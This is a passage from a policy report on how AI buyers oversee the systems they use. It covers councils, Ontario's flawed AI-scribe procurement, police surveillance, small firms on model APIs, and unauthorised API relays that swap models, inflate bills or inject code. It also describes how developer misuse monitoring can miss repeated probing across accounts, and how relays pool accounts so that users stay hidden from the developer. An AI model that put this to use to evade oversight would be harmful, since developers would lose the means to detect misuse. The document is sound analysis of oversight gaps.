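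The two groups differ in what the state requires of them as well as in size. The state requires its agencies to follow a policy on AI and assess the risks of their projects. It does not require this of councils, though the auditor recommended that it do so by June 2026. Neither group has to consider AI specifically when purchasing, and only 3 percent of councils and one of the ten agencies had done so. This suggests that agencies develop oversight partly because someone requires it. The comparison is limited, however, because the auditor chose the ten agencies for their use of AI and examined them some months after the councils.

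A large agency can take precautions with a private company's AI that a small council could hardly manage alone. Before Transport for NSW used AI cameras to detect drivers without seatbelts, a state committee reviewed the plan, parliament amended the law and university researchers estimated that the system would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years. At least three people check the images before a driver gets a fine, and the agency audits the system regularly.

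Council use of AI seems to be growing quickly. In the neighbouring state of Victoria, the law firm Maddocks surveyed 337 council officers in late 2025 and another 100 in June 2026. According to IDM's *Victorian Councils' Widening AI Governance Gap*, the share who said their council used AI rose from 68 to 92 percent, and almost two thirds of officers were using it without clear governance. These are officers' impressions, and a law firm has an interest in councils worrying about compliance. Still, the results are consistent with AI spreading faster than the ability to oversee it.

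### Ontario's AI scribes

Ontario's provincial government made some of the same mistakes as much smaller buyers, even though it has about 55,000 staff, a central technology ministry and an AI framework dating from 2023. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) documents these mistakes.

The most detailed case concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors so that clinics and doctors could choose a product without vetting it themselves. This could have given small recipients the expertise they lacked. To qualify, vendors had to declare that they met certain requirements. They then received two simulated recordings, produced notes from them in their own time and sent in the results. Medical professionals compared the notes with the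 recordings and found errors from all 20 approved vendors:

- Nine systems invented information, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

The evaluators had the access and skill to test the products and found faults, but their findings counted for little in the scoring. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4 percent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 percent. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still earned up to 437 points, above the pass mark of 371. Vendors did not have to demonstrate their products live, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best notes. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit or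 certificate.

Will Falk, a consultant who had written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, called the criticism unfair. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the auditor had judged scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better and that every serious user expects clinicians to review the notes. He is probably right about the newer products, and an audit of a purchase cannot measure how often today's notes mislead anyone. A doctor who was present at the appointment also has a good chance of spotting the wrong drug in the notes. But the province relied on doctors to review the notes without requiring the software to make them confirm that they had, so it could not verify that they did.

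The ministry had also bought face recognition software to verify people's identities online. The vendor tested the software on 214 people in 2022, a sample it described as too small. A second test, of the software's ability to detect impostors, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either test. It has since told the auditor that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testing and the option of verifying identity in person.

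Staff also brought in AI that the province had not bought. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website it had approved, but other sites accounted for 94 percent of staff use between April and August 2025. Only 3 percent of staff had taken the voluntary course on using AI responsibly. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot now has about 23,000 users a month. Unapproved tools can expose private information. At an Ontario hospital in 2024, a transcription tool that a former employee had used without approval recorded a discussion of patients and automatically emailed the notes to current and former staff.

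### Police cameras and drones

US police forces have good reasons to want AI. A plate reader can find a stolen car without an officer watching the road, and a drone can often reach an emergency before a patrol car and show whether anyone needs help. Heber City's chief valued the hours that report-writing software could save. Vendors can reasonably argue that a free trial lets a department test whether a product is useful before taxpayers pay for it.

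Local governments can refuse a vendor, but a trial or contract can be hard to end. EFF, which campaigns against much of this technology, reports that Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay $90,000 a year for the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, which produced frequent false alarms. The police kept using it when the company offered it free. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract with Flock, after weeks of protest about sharing data with immigration authorities. The mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them. EFF's review of 2025 still counts Denver among at least 23 jurisdictions that it says ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes.

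Other councils have stayed with Flock. Costa Mesa, California, decided in July 2026 to keep its three-year contract, according to The Intercept's *Flock Donations to Local Politicians’ Groups Skyrocket* (2026). Flock has also been giving much more money to associations of mayors and governors, who control many of its contracts. The donations give Flock access to these officials, though they don't prove that any decision changed as a result.

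Officials do review some donations to the police. In San Francisco, the police commission, the board of supervisors and the mayor all approved a $9.4 million gift from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen for a real-time crime centre. EFF's *San Francisco Gets An Invasive Billionaire-Bought Surveillance HQ* (2025) objects that the centre would move into an office belonging to Larsen's company. Voters had already passed a Larsen-backed measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year without the usual oversight. The police could therefore add tools to the centre before anyone reviewed them.

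A careful review at the time of purchase can soon be out of date. Flock's cameras began as plate readers, but the company has added a search that finds vehicles from a description in ordinary language. The search works on images from cameras already in place, so a council that approved plate readers may now have a more powerful system without having voted on it. Contracts can also grow to include other products. Flock now sells drones, which can carry plate readers over places that pole-mounted cameras can't cover. Denver's police have tested Flock's drones alongside a rival system from Skydio and Axon.

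Police forces need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, and the number of these waivers has grown since April 2025. The waiver covers flight safety but not whether the software identifies people or vehicles accurately, so a police force can get one without anyone having tested its AI.

The buyer may also lose track of who is using its data. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Maass reported on the technology site Techdirt that agencies commonly searched thousands of camera networks at once, even with no reason to think that a car had left the region. Hundreds of the searches concerned protests, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. A city that shares its cameras this way has to oversee searches by outside police forces as well as its own,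 and even if it has a strict policy for its own officers, it can't discipline an officer in another state.

### The weakest parts of oversight capacity

Knowing what AI they use is the first of the five parts of oversight capacity, and the one small agencies most often lack. Only a tenth of the New South Wales councils had a full inventory. Small purchases and software updates will keep making it harder for agencies to know what they use. This is also probably the easiest part to fix, since six of the ten large agencies had managed it and keeping a list doesn't take an AI expert.

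Governments of every size have few people with the skill to test AI. City employees couldn't interpret vendors' figures, and Ontario's ministry accepted a test on 214 people. Buyers also often lacked the access they needed for testing, mostly because vendors refused to share information and buyers had not made sharing it a condition of the sale. The evidence is more mixed on whether governments can stop using AI. Cities have rejected Flock contracts and dropped Zoom, but have struggled to remove AI from software they could not do without.

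Much less is known about whether agencies notice failures in daily use. Few of these studies looked for failures, and most of the evidence comes from what officials said about their own organisations. Officials cannot report tools they don't know about, and may describe the policy rather than the practice for those they do. The studies also come from only four wealthy countries, so they provide little evidence about local governments elsewhere.

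Ontario's evaluation is the only one here that compared the systems' output with a known correct answer, and it used two simulated appointments. A much better test would take a sample of real appointments, with patients' consent, and compare the recordings with the notes that doctors signed. That would show how many errors the current scribes make and how many doctors catch.

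## Firms that use a model through its developer's API

Small firms rarely have anything like a purchasing committee or an auditor general to examine their choice of AI. A firm can open an account with a developer and start building on one of the world's most capable models the same day. The developer monitors its customers for misuse, so these firms get more attention from their supplier than most recipients do. But a small firm's product can fail in many ways that don't involve misuse.

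### One refund request

Suppose a company with ten employees sells coffee machines online. It has built a customer-service agent, a program that answers messages and can issue refunds. A customer writes that her grinder arrived broken and asks for her $80 back.

1. The firm's software receives the message, looks up the order and combines them with the firm's refund policy into a prompt, the text that the model will respond to. The firm can read, log or change any of this, or pass the customer to a human.
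2. The software sends the prompt to the developer with a key that identifies the firm's account. Other companies may handle it on the way. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses. Some firms also go through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests on.
3. On the developer's servers, automated systems can screen the prompt for misuse, and the model writes a reply. The developer can log the text, refuse the request, suspend the account or change the model. The firm can do none of this, and mostly can't see it happen.
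4. The reply comes back with an instruction to refund $80. The model can't move money, so the firm's software has to carry out the instruction. The firm can log the reply, and it can block the refund if the amount is more than the customer paid.
5. The payment company returns the money. A week later the firm may discover that the agent refunded the wrong order. The developer won't know unless someone reports it.

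The developer can see patterns across its customers. If a fraudster tries the same trick on 40 shops, each shop sees one odd refund, while the developer may have 40 similar conversations in its logs. But a mistaken refund looks like a correct one in those logs, because the developer doesn't know whether the product was broken. The shop can find that out, but it can't tell whether a mistake came from its own instructions, the model, a fault on the developer's servers or a change the developer made overnight.

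### What the developer logs

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets the same 30-day limit for API customers in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, with exceptions for legal requirements and for enforcing its usage policy.

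Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their text after answering the request. This protects the shop's customers but makes misuse harder to detect. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they can miss people who probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across several accounts. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks under such agreements.

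OpenAI also makes firms with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. It can withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk. It has to tell the customer in writing, and its staff may then read conversations that its software flags.

In 2026 both developers looked for ways to monitor these customers without having staff read their conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required that all traffic on those models be kept for 30 days, partly to defend against new kinds of cyberattack. Some business customers objected. On 1 September the company announced a system that gives customers more control over their data and allows automated monitoring without human review by Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

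OpenAI announced its own system in August. Software examines related interactions together and reports the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI, but not what anyone wrote. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate. This could combine the developer's view of patterns with the firm's knowledge of consequences, at least for serious misuse. But customers with zero retention have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements, which is demanding for a ten-person company.

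### What the developer's checks leave out

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. The developer can monitor for breaches, ban the accounts of repeat offenders, and check identities to tie accounts to real people or companies. It can learn a good deal about its customers this way, but very little about whether a shop's AI agent applies the shop's refund policy correctly. If the agent tells someone that a two-year warranty lasts one year, the shop may have a legal problem even if nobody has broken the developer's rules.

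The table divides the five parts of oversight capacity for the coffee-machine company.

| Part | The firm | The developer | Often nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is in use | The agent and the model's name | What runs behind that name | Why an answer changed |
| Access to test | The whole agent, by sending it messages | The model itself | Model and agent together |
| Skill to test | Knows the refund rules | Knows how to test models | Knows both |
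| Noticing failures | Errors that customers report | Misuse, including across accounts | Plausible errors that nobody reports |
| Power to correct or stop | The agent, its instructions and its refund limit | The model and the account | Keeping a retired model running |

The firm could build a useful test without any expertise in AI, for example by running 100 old refund requests through the agent and comparing the results with what its staff decided at the time. Even if the agent made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 requests a month, that would mean up to 30 wrong decisions. A refund limit in the firm's own software protects better against expensive mistakes, because it works whatever the model does.

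### A fault that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and September 2025, bugs on Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, including answers to API customers. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the earliest bug to 5 August and its repair to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug affected 16 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

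Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, and privacy controls limited what its engineers could see of users' conversations, according to *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about the company's explanation. Detailed complaints from users helped Anthropic identify the bugs. The company therefore depended on its customers to notice failures that only it could fix. A small firm whose agent gave a few strange answers that month would have had little reason to suspect Anthropic's servers, and would probably have started rewriting its own instructions to the agent.

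Firms that build on an API avoid some faults that affect the developer's own products. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led to six weeks of complaints about its quality. The changes affected the product built around the model but not the API, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

### Changes behind the same name

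API suppliers typically let customers choose a fixed version of a model, which implies that it will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to check whether it does. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach particular models. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers flagged only jumps far outside the usual range.

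The researchers found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though the sample's average rate would have produced about six. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which companies other than the developer can host. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two, including Nebius, said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

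Most endpoints don't disclose these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the model's answers (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). They searched for prompts where two words were almost equally likely to begin the answer. Even a tiny change to the model can then stop one of those words from appearing. Eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored for 23 days changed and stayed changed. One supplier confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

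The later study selected cheap endpoints, so its rate probably doesn't apply to the leading developers' main models. Together, the studies suggest that a firm gets a steadier model from a developer such as OpenAI than from some of the companies that host open-weight models. Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better or worse.

### Upgrades that make some answers worse

For a firm that deals directly with the developer, announced upgrades are probably a bigger risk than secret ones. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the effect of changing only the model's name. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions 50 times each. They repeated the questions because a model can give different answers to the same question, so one right answer from the old model and one wrong answer from the new model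 could be luck. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 on a test of following instructions, but it did reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the prompts. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the average by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not have noticed any decline, but the coffee-machine company's software has to extract the refund amount from the reply and could fail because of a stray symbol. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so fewer answers would probably change in routine work.

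The effect of an upgrade can also depend on how the customer wrote the prompt, so a developer can't tell every customer in advance whether performance will improve or decline. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab had models grade how well passages answered search queries. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.8 to 35.6 percent with one prompt, but raised it from 39 to 45 percent with another.

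Firms are especially exposed to model updates when they rely on behavior their prompts don't ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large declines in how often a model met a requirement after an update were almost twice as common when the prompt left the requirement out as when it stated it. One minor update to GPT-4o made the model 14 percent less likely to mention customer support information. A shop whose agent had always told people whom to call would have had little reason to write an instruction about it or test for it.

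A firm's test results apply only to the version of the model it tested. If the supplier changes the model but keeps its name, the results may no longer apply, and the firm may not know. Suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose what got worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), so customers have to find out for themselves.

### When the developer retires a model

Firms can't avoid upgrades by staying with an old version, because developers eventually switch it off. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models and advises customers to test a replacement well before the deadline. A firm that has lost track of which models it uses can download a list for each of its API keys. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models but as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI advises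 against using previews for critical work unless the customer can switch models at short notice.

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classified 40 percent as repairs to a live product and 45 percent as planned changes that didn't mention a failure. So roughly a third of all the replacements were repairs made after the shutdown.

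Some failures were hard to spot. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its error-handling code hid the fact that the model was no longer available. Only 4.5 percent of the programmers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although some programmers may have tested the new model without saying so.

Longer notice seems to help customers switch on time. With 60 to 114 days' notice, about 89 percent of the replacements for Anthropic's models came late, compared with 13 percent for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because customers of the OpenAI service had to rewrite code rather than just change a model's name, which may have encouraged them to plan.

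In New South Wales, large agencies had better oversight than small councils, but Kim found no such advantage for popular software projects. About four in five replacements came late at every level of popularity. Projects that had already been through one retirement did no better the next time. Popularity is a poor proxy for firm size, and a search of public code misses most commercial products. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that only small recipients neglect this kind of maintenance.

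### Is this the safest route?

On Brammer's scale of access, both kinds of API rank below any model that people can download. With an API, the developer can refuse a dangerous request, ban the account or withdraw the model. It can also repair a fault for every customer at once, as Anthropic did in 2025, which nobody can do for downloaded copies. This control is a strong argument for APIs if the worry is that someone will use a model to help build a weapon. Small firms also benefit because the developer's staff do security work that the firms could not afford.

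The same control makes customers dependent on the developer. They can't examine the model, keep a version they have tested or confirm that the developer carried out its checks. One fault can reach all of them in the same week. Governments can also use the developer's control, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Customers can leave, but only 8 percent of the replacements in Kim's study moved to a different supplier, and customers whose product had broken were no more likely to switch. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but customers have to arrange this with the sales team, which is unlikely to prioritize a ten-person firm.

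An API is probably the safest route for preventing deliberate misuse, though less so when the developer keeps no record of what customers send. It protects much less against ordinary mistakes, for which the firm's own tests and refund limits matter more. Developers could help with these mistakes, without giving up any control over misuse, by announcing every change to a model, publishing what got worse and giving a year's notice of retirements. But running old models takes computing power that developers could use for new ones.

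Independent monitoring can supply some of the missing information cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of hourly checks at 52 cents per endpoint per year. But monitoring works only while suppliers allow it. During their earlier study, Chauvin and colleagues discovered that in September 2025 OpenAI had stopped accepting requests for one-token answers from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. OpenAI still accepted these requests on its own API.

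## Access resold by third parties

The coffee-machine company can buy access to the same model from a cloud provider, a marketplace or a small website instead of the developer. The answers arrive in much the same format whoever the seller is. But the seller can decide which model answers, so a customer who pays for an expensive model may get a cheaper one and often can't tell from the answer.

### Authorised resale and unauthorised relays

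Much resale has the developer's permission. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own clouds, integrators build models into systems for their clients, and companies such as Axon sell products that run on another company's model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the Amazon and Google versions as the standard for genuine Claude answers in its test for substitutes. But permission doesn't settle who is responsible for a fault, as English councils found with suppliers that hadn't developed the AI they sold.

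Relays can also be ordinary business tools. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), programmers use them to manage keys, switch between models, save money and fall back on a second model when the first fails. An unauthorised relay, or shadow API, offers the same conveniences without the model developer's permission. Developers' terms prohibit the resale of API keys, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and Anthropic also forbids sales in regions it doesn't support.

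### How an unauthorised relay works

Starting a relay takes little money or skill. Operators described the business in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a China Newsweek report on whether the easy money in relays is ending. The operator registers or buys many accounts with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and pools them. A server outside China receives customers' requests, forwards them through the pooled accounts and returns the answers through an interface that looks like the developer's own. Free software handles the forwarding, billing and customer accounts. One operator said starting costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, roughly $300 to $700.

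Customers use resellers for the lower price, the ease of payment and access from countries where the developer doesn't sell. OpenAI's API isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Lenhard (2026), in the company blog post *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found $3,333 of Anthropic credit on sale for 425 yuan, about 2 percent of the official price. An operator told China Newsweek that access at less than a tenth of the official price generally comes from illicit methods, such as collecting free credits with mass-registered accounts or using stolen card details.

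Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these relays. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives that figure in its headline, but its summary says "over 10,800". The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building sell access to Claude, according to an occupant.

### What the operator can read and change

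Encryption protects the customer's connection to the relay, but the relay decrypts each request before sending it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay can therefore read the prompts, the output of any programs the model is using, and any passwords in the traffic. A lawyer told China Newsweek that people package users' complete conversations, especially those about programming, and sell them to model developers as training data. On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about this trade and about relays that pass off basic models as advanced ones.

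The operator can also change the customer's instructions, the choice of model, the answer and the number of tokens on the bill. This is especially dangerous for agents, which act on what they receive. If the coffee-machine company used a relay, a dishonest operator could change the refund from $80 to $800, and only the limit in the company's own software would stop the payment. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the magazine that her group had tested more than 400 relays. Nine injected malicious code, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

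### Shadow APIs in academic research

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the published code of papers from two AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 called at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They could not verify who ran 15 of the 17 services.

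They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. In the worst result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam through Google's API, but about 37 percent through each of the three services. The researchers also ran a fingerprint test, which sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of those services charged the full GPT-5 price.

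Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, so a cheap substitute probably didn't cause the collapse in medical accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the wrong settings, cut prompts short or altered them. Any of these faults would make a medical app just as unreliable, but a test of the model's identity wouldn't detect them.

Some of the 11 failures may also be false alarms. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a more expensive model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and a relay has no obvious reason to make that substitution. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on endpoints whose models they knew, and it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine ones. But Fang and colleagues found that the same tool raised false alarms on 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce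 seven or eight failures. The evidence is stronger in the GPT-5 cases, because a second statistical test also distinguished both services' answers from OpenAI's.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the developer, and the other ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly but cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, and flagged the relay if the difference in accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

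They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07), so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The flagged relays also varied widely. One cheap relay answered 41 percent of the Claude questions correctly, against 100 percent for Anthropic's API, while another was flagged for a gap of less than 6 points. Extra instructions or a tendency to refuse questions can also lower a score, so a flag doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model.

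The researchers also told the models not to call any tools, the outside programs through which an agent acts. Four relays returned tool calls anyway, though 24 of the 30 calls came from one relay. The official APIs returned none. The researchers' software didn't carry out the calls, but a carelessly written application might have. This is a good reason for the customer's own software to block forbidden actions.

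The relays did better on malicious code. Wu and colleagues confirmed none in 3,332 answers to programming and setup requests. This doesn't contradict Liu's findings, because Wu's requests were simple and contained no passwords, and some attacks may start only when there is something to steal.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, OpenAI's API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. The relays may have added long hidden instructions or inflated the count. At one of the five, the researchers could compare the bill with the account balance, and they confirmed that customers pay for the extra tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that misreported tokens leave no trace in the output, so customers can't detect them from the answers alone.

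Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. They flagged nine combinations both times, while five lost their flag and two gained one. The forbidden tool calls had stopped. One relay that charged the official price went from slightly better than OpenAI's API to 25 points worse. Some of its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others were correct, so some requests may have been reaching an older model. The researchers did not measure how often a flag would change at a relay that had changed nothing, so some of these changes may be noise.

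### Why the rates differ

Other counts are lower. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints, and repeated signs at 2 of the 149 with enough data. BazaarLink is a company that publishes relay data and its own detection software, so its count comes from the industry, not academics.

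| Count | What it covers | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 services | 11 | 46% |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 combinations at 20 relays | 14 | 39% |
| Wu and colleagues, both rounds | 35 combinations | 9 | 26% |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on 6 platforms | 7 | 25% |
| BazaarLink, any sign | 171 endpoints | 10 | 6% |
| BazaarLink, repeated signs | 149 endpoints | 2 | 1% |

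Part of the difference comes from how failures were counted. In Wu and colleagues' results, 45 percent of relays had at least one flag in the first round, but 26 percent of combinations had a flag in both rounds. BazaarLink combined several kinds of evidence before it reported a substitution, which should reduce false alarms but may miss real cases. It ran 625 tests, fewer than four per endpoint.

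The samples differ too. Zhang and colleagues tested services that were popular with researchers, many of them in countries where the developers don't sell. Wu and colleagues chose cheap relays for half of their sample. Price may well matter. Seven of the platforms that Fang and colleagues examined sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the cheap version failed at five of them, while the higher-priced version failed at only one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but their comparison covered only 24 endpoints. None of these studies sampled the market at random, so they can't be used to estimate what share of relays cheat.

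### How a customer can test for substitution

A customer can detect model substitution by asking questions that the real model usually gets right and a likely substitute usually gets wrong. Suppose the real model answers 95 percent of these questions correctly and the substitute 35 percent. If the relay swaps every request, a dozen or so questions will probably expose it. If it swaps only 15 percent of them, its expected accuracy is:

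0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 35% = 86%

The customer then has to tell 86 percent from 95 percent, even though luck affects both scores. Suppose she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest relay. The number of questions she must send to each endpoint is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.905 × 0.095) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.14)]² ÷ 0.09² ≈ 165

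Here 0.905 is the average of the two accuracies and 0.09 is the gap between them. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent error rate and the 80 percent power. Smaller gaps take many more questions to detect. If the relay swaps 5 percent of requests, the gap is 3 points and the customer needs about 1,060 questions.

The formula assumes independent answers, so the customer needs 165 different questions. A model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test, which drew its 125 answers from 25 questions.

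It is cheap to test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to serve. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that tell a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices over 50 repetitions can identify it. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models the study priced, and was correct for these models more than 99 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues use questions about obscure facts, including some that the real model reliably gets wrong, and their method costs about 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes a broader tool that also examines bills, response times and longer conversations.

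The harder requirement is a trusted source of genuine answers, which normally means the official API. The 95 percent in the example was measured on the real model and may change when the developer updates it. Without a new measurement, the customer can't tell a dishonest relay from an update that made some answers worse. But many people use relays because they can't get or afford official access, so the customers who depend on relays most are often the least able to test them. Someone with official access could share a stored set of genuine answers, which would work until the next update.

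A test can find a clear difference between a relay's answers and those of the genuine model without showing what caused it. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the test rejected a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99 percent of the time when the model was told to answer in lower case. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a real substitution can come from a configuration mistake or an attempt to control costs, as well as from deception. A customer who finds a difference therefore has good reason to leave the relay, but does not yet have enough evidence to accuse it of fraud.

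### The limits of software tests and the case for trusted hardware

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well customers can detect substitution with software alone. A host can save money by running a compressed copy of the right model, with its numbers stored less precisely, and this can barely change the answers. One version of Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8 percent afterwards. Output also differs between honest hosts. The researchers ran two open-weight models on their own computers and compared the output with that of commercial hosts, with random variation turned off. Over 100 prompts, the texts never matched exactly.

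Some suppliers disclose word probabilities, which give a much stronger signal, but the customer also needs a copy of the real model for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a supplier determined to cheat, and the conference version of their paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, calls such methods "fundamentally unreliable".

The most profitable kind of cheating by resellers now seems easier to detect than it once did. Fang and colleagues' test detected all 155 cases in which a different model of similar or lower price replaced the real one, and it flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. Compressed copies of the real model are probably still hard to detect, but they harm the customer less.

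Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. It can produce a signed proof of which model it is running. In their tests, using one reduced the amount of text the system could produce by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 percent with one request at a time. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, which seems a good trade for someone buying from an anonymous website.

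However, the seller has to install the hardware and publish the proofs, and a dishonest relay has no reason to do so. A proof from the model's host also doesn't show that the relay delivered the answer unchanged. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the relay itself inside sealed hardware, so its operator can't read or alter what passes through. Honest relays could distinguish themselves this way, but only if customers learn to ask for it.

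### Who answers for a resold model

When access goes through an unauthorised relay, the developer and the user each see only the relay. One operator told China Newsweek that a single account had served several dozen people in a day. To the developer, they all look like one busy customer. If one of them seeks help with a cyberattack, the developer can ban the account, but this cuts off everyone else who shares it, and the attacker can move to another relay.

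The user loses the developer's help as well. Warnings that the developer is about to retire a model go to the account holder, who may not pass them on. When answers get worse, the user can't tell whether the developer or the relay is at fault, and the developer has no record of her as a customer. Authorised resale can also hide the user from the developer, but a contract can require an authorised reseller to pass on warnings and investigate misuse.

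Users of an unauthorised relay can complain only to its operator, whose name they may not know. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, two had already closed. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator announced that he was shutting down after police detained him for 37 days over how he obtained his access. He said he could not refund his customers' balances.

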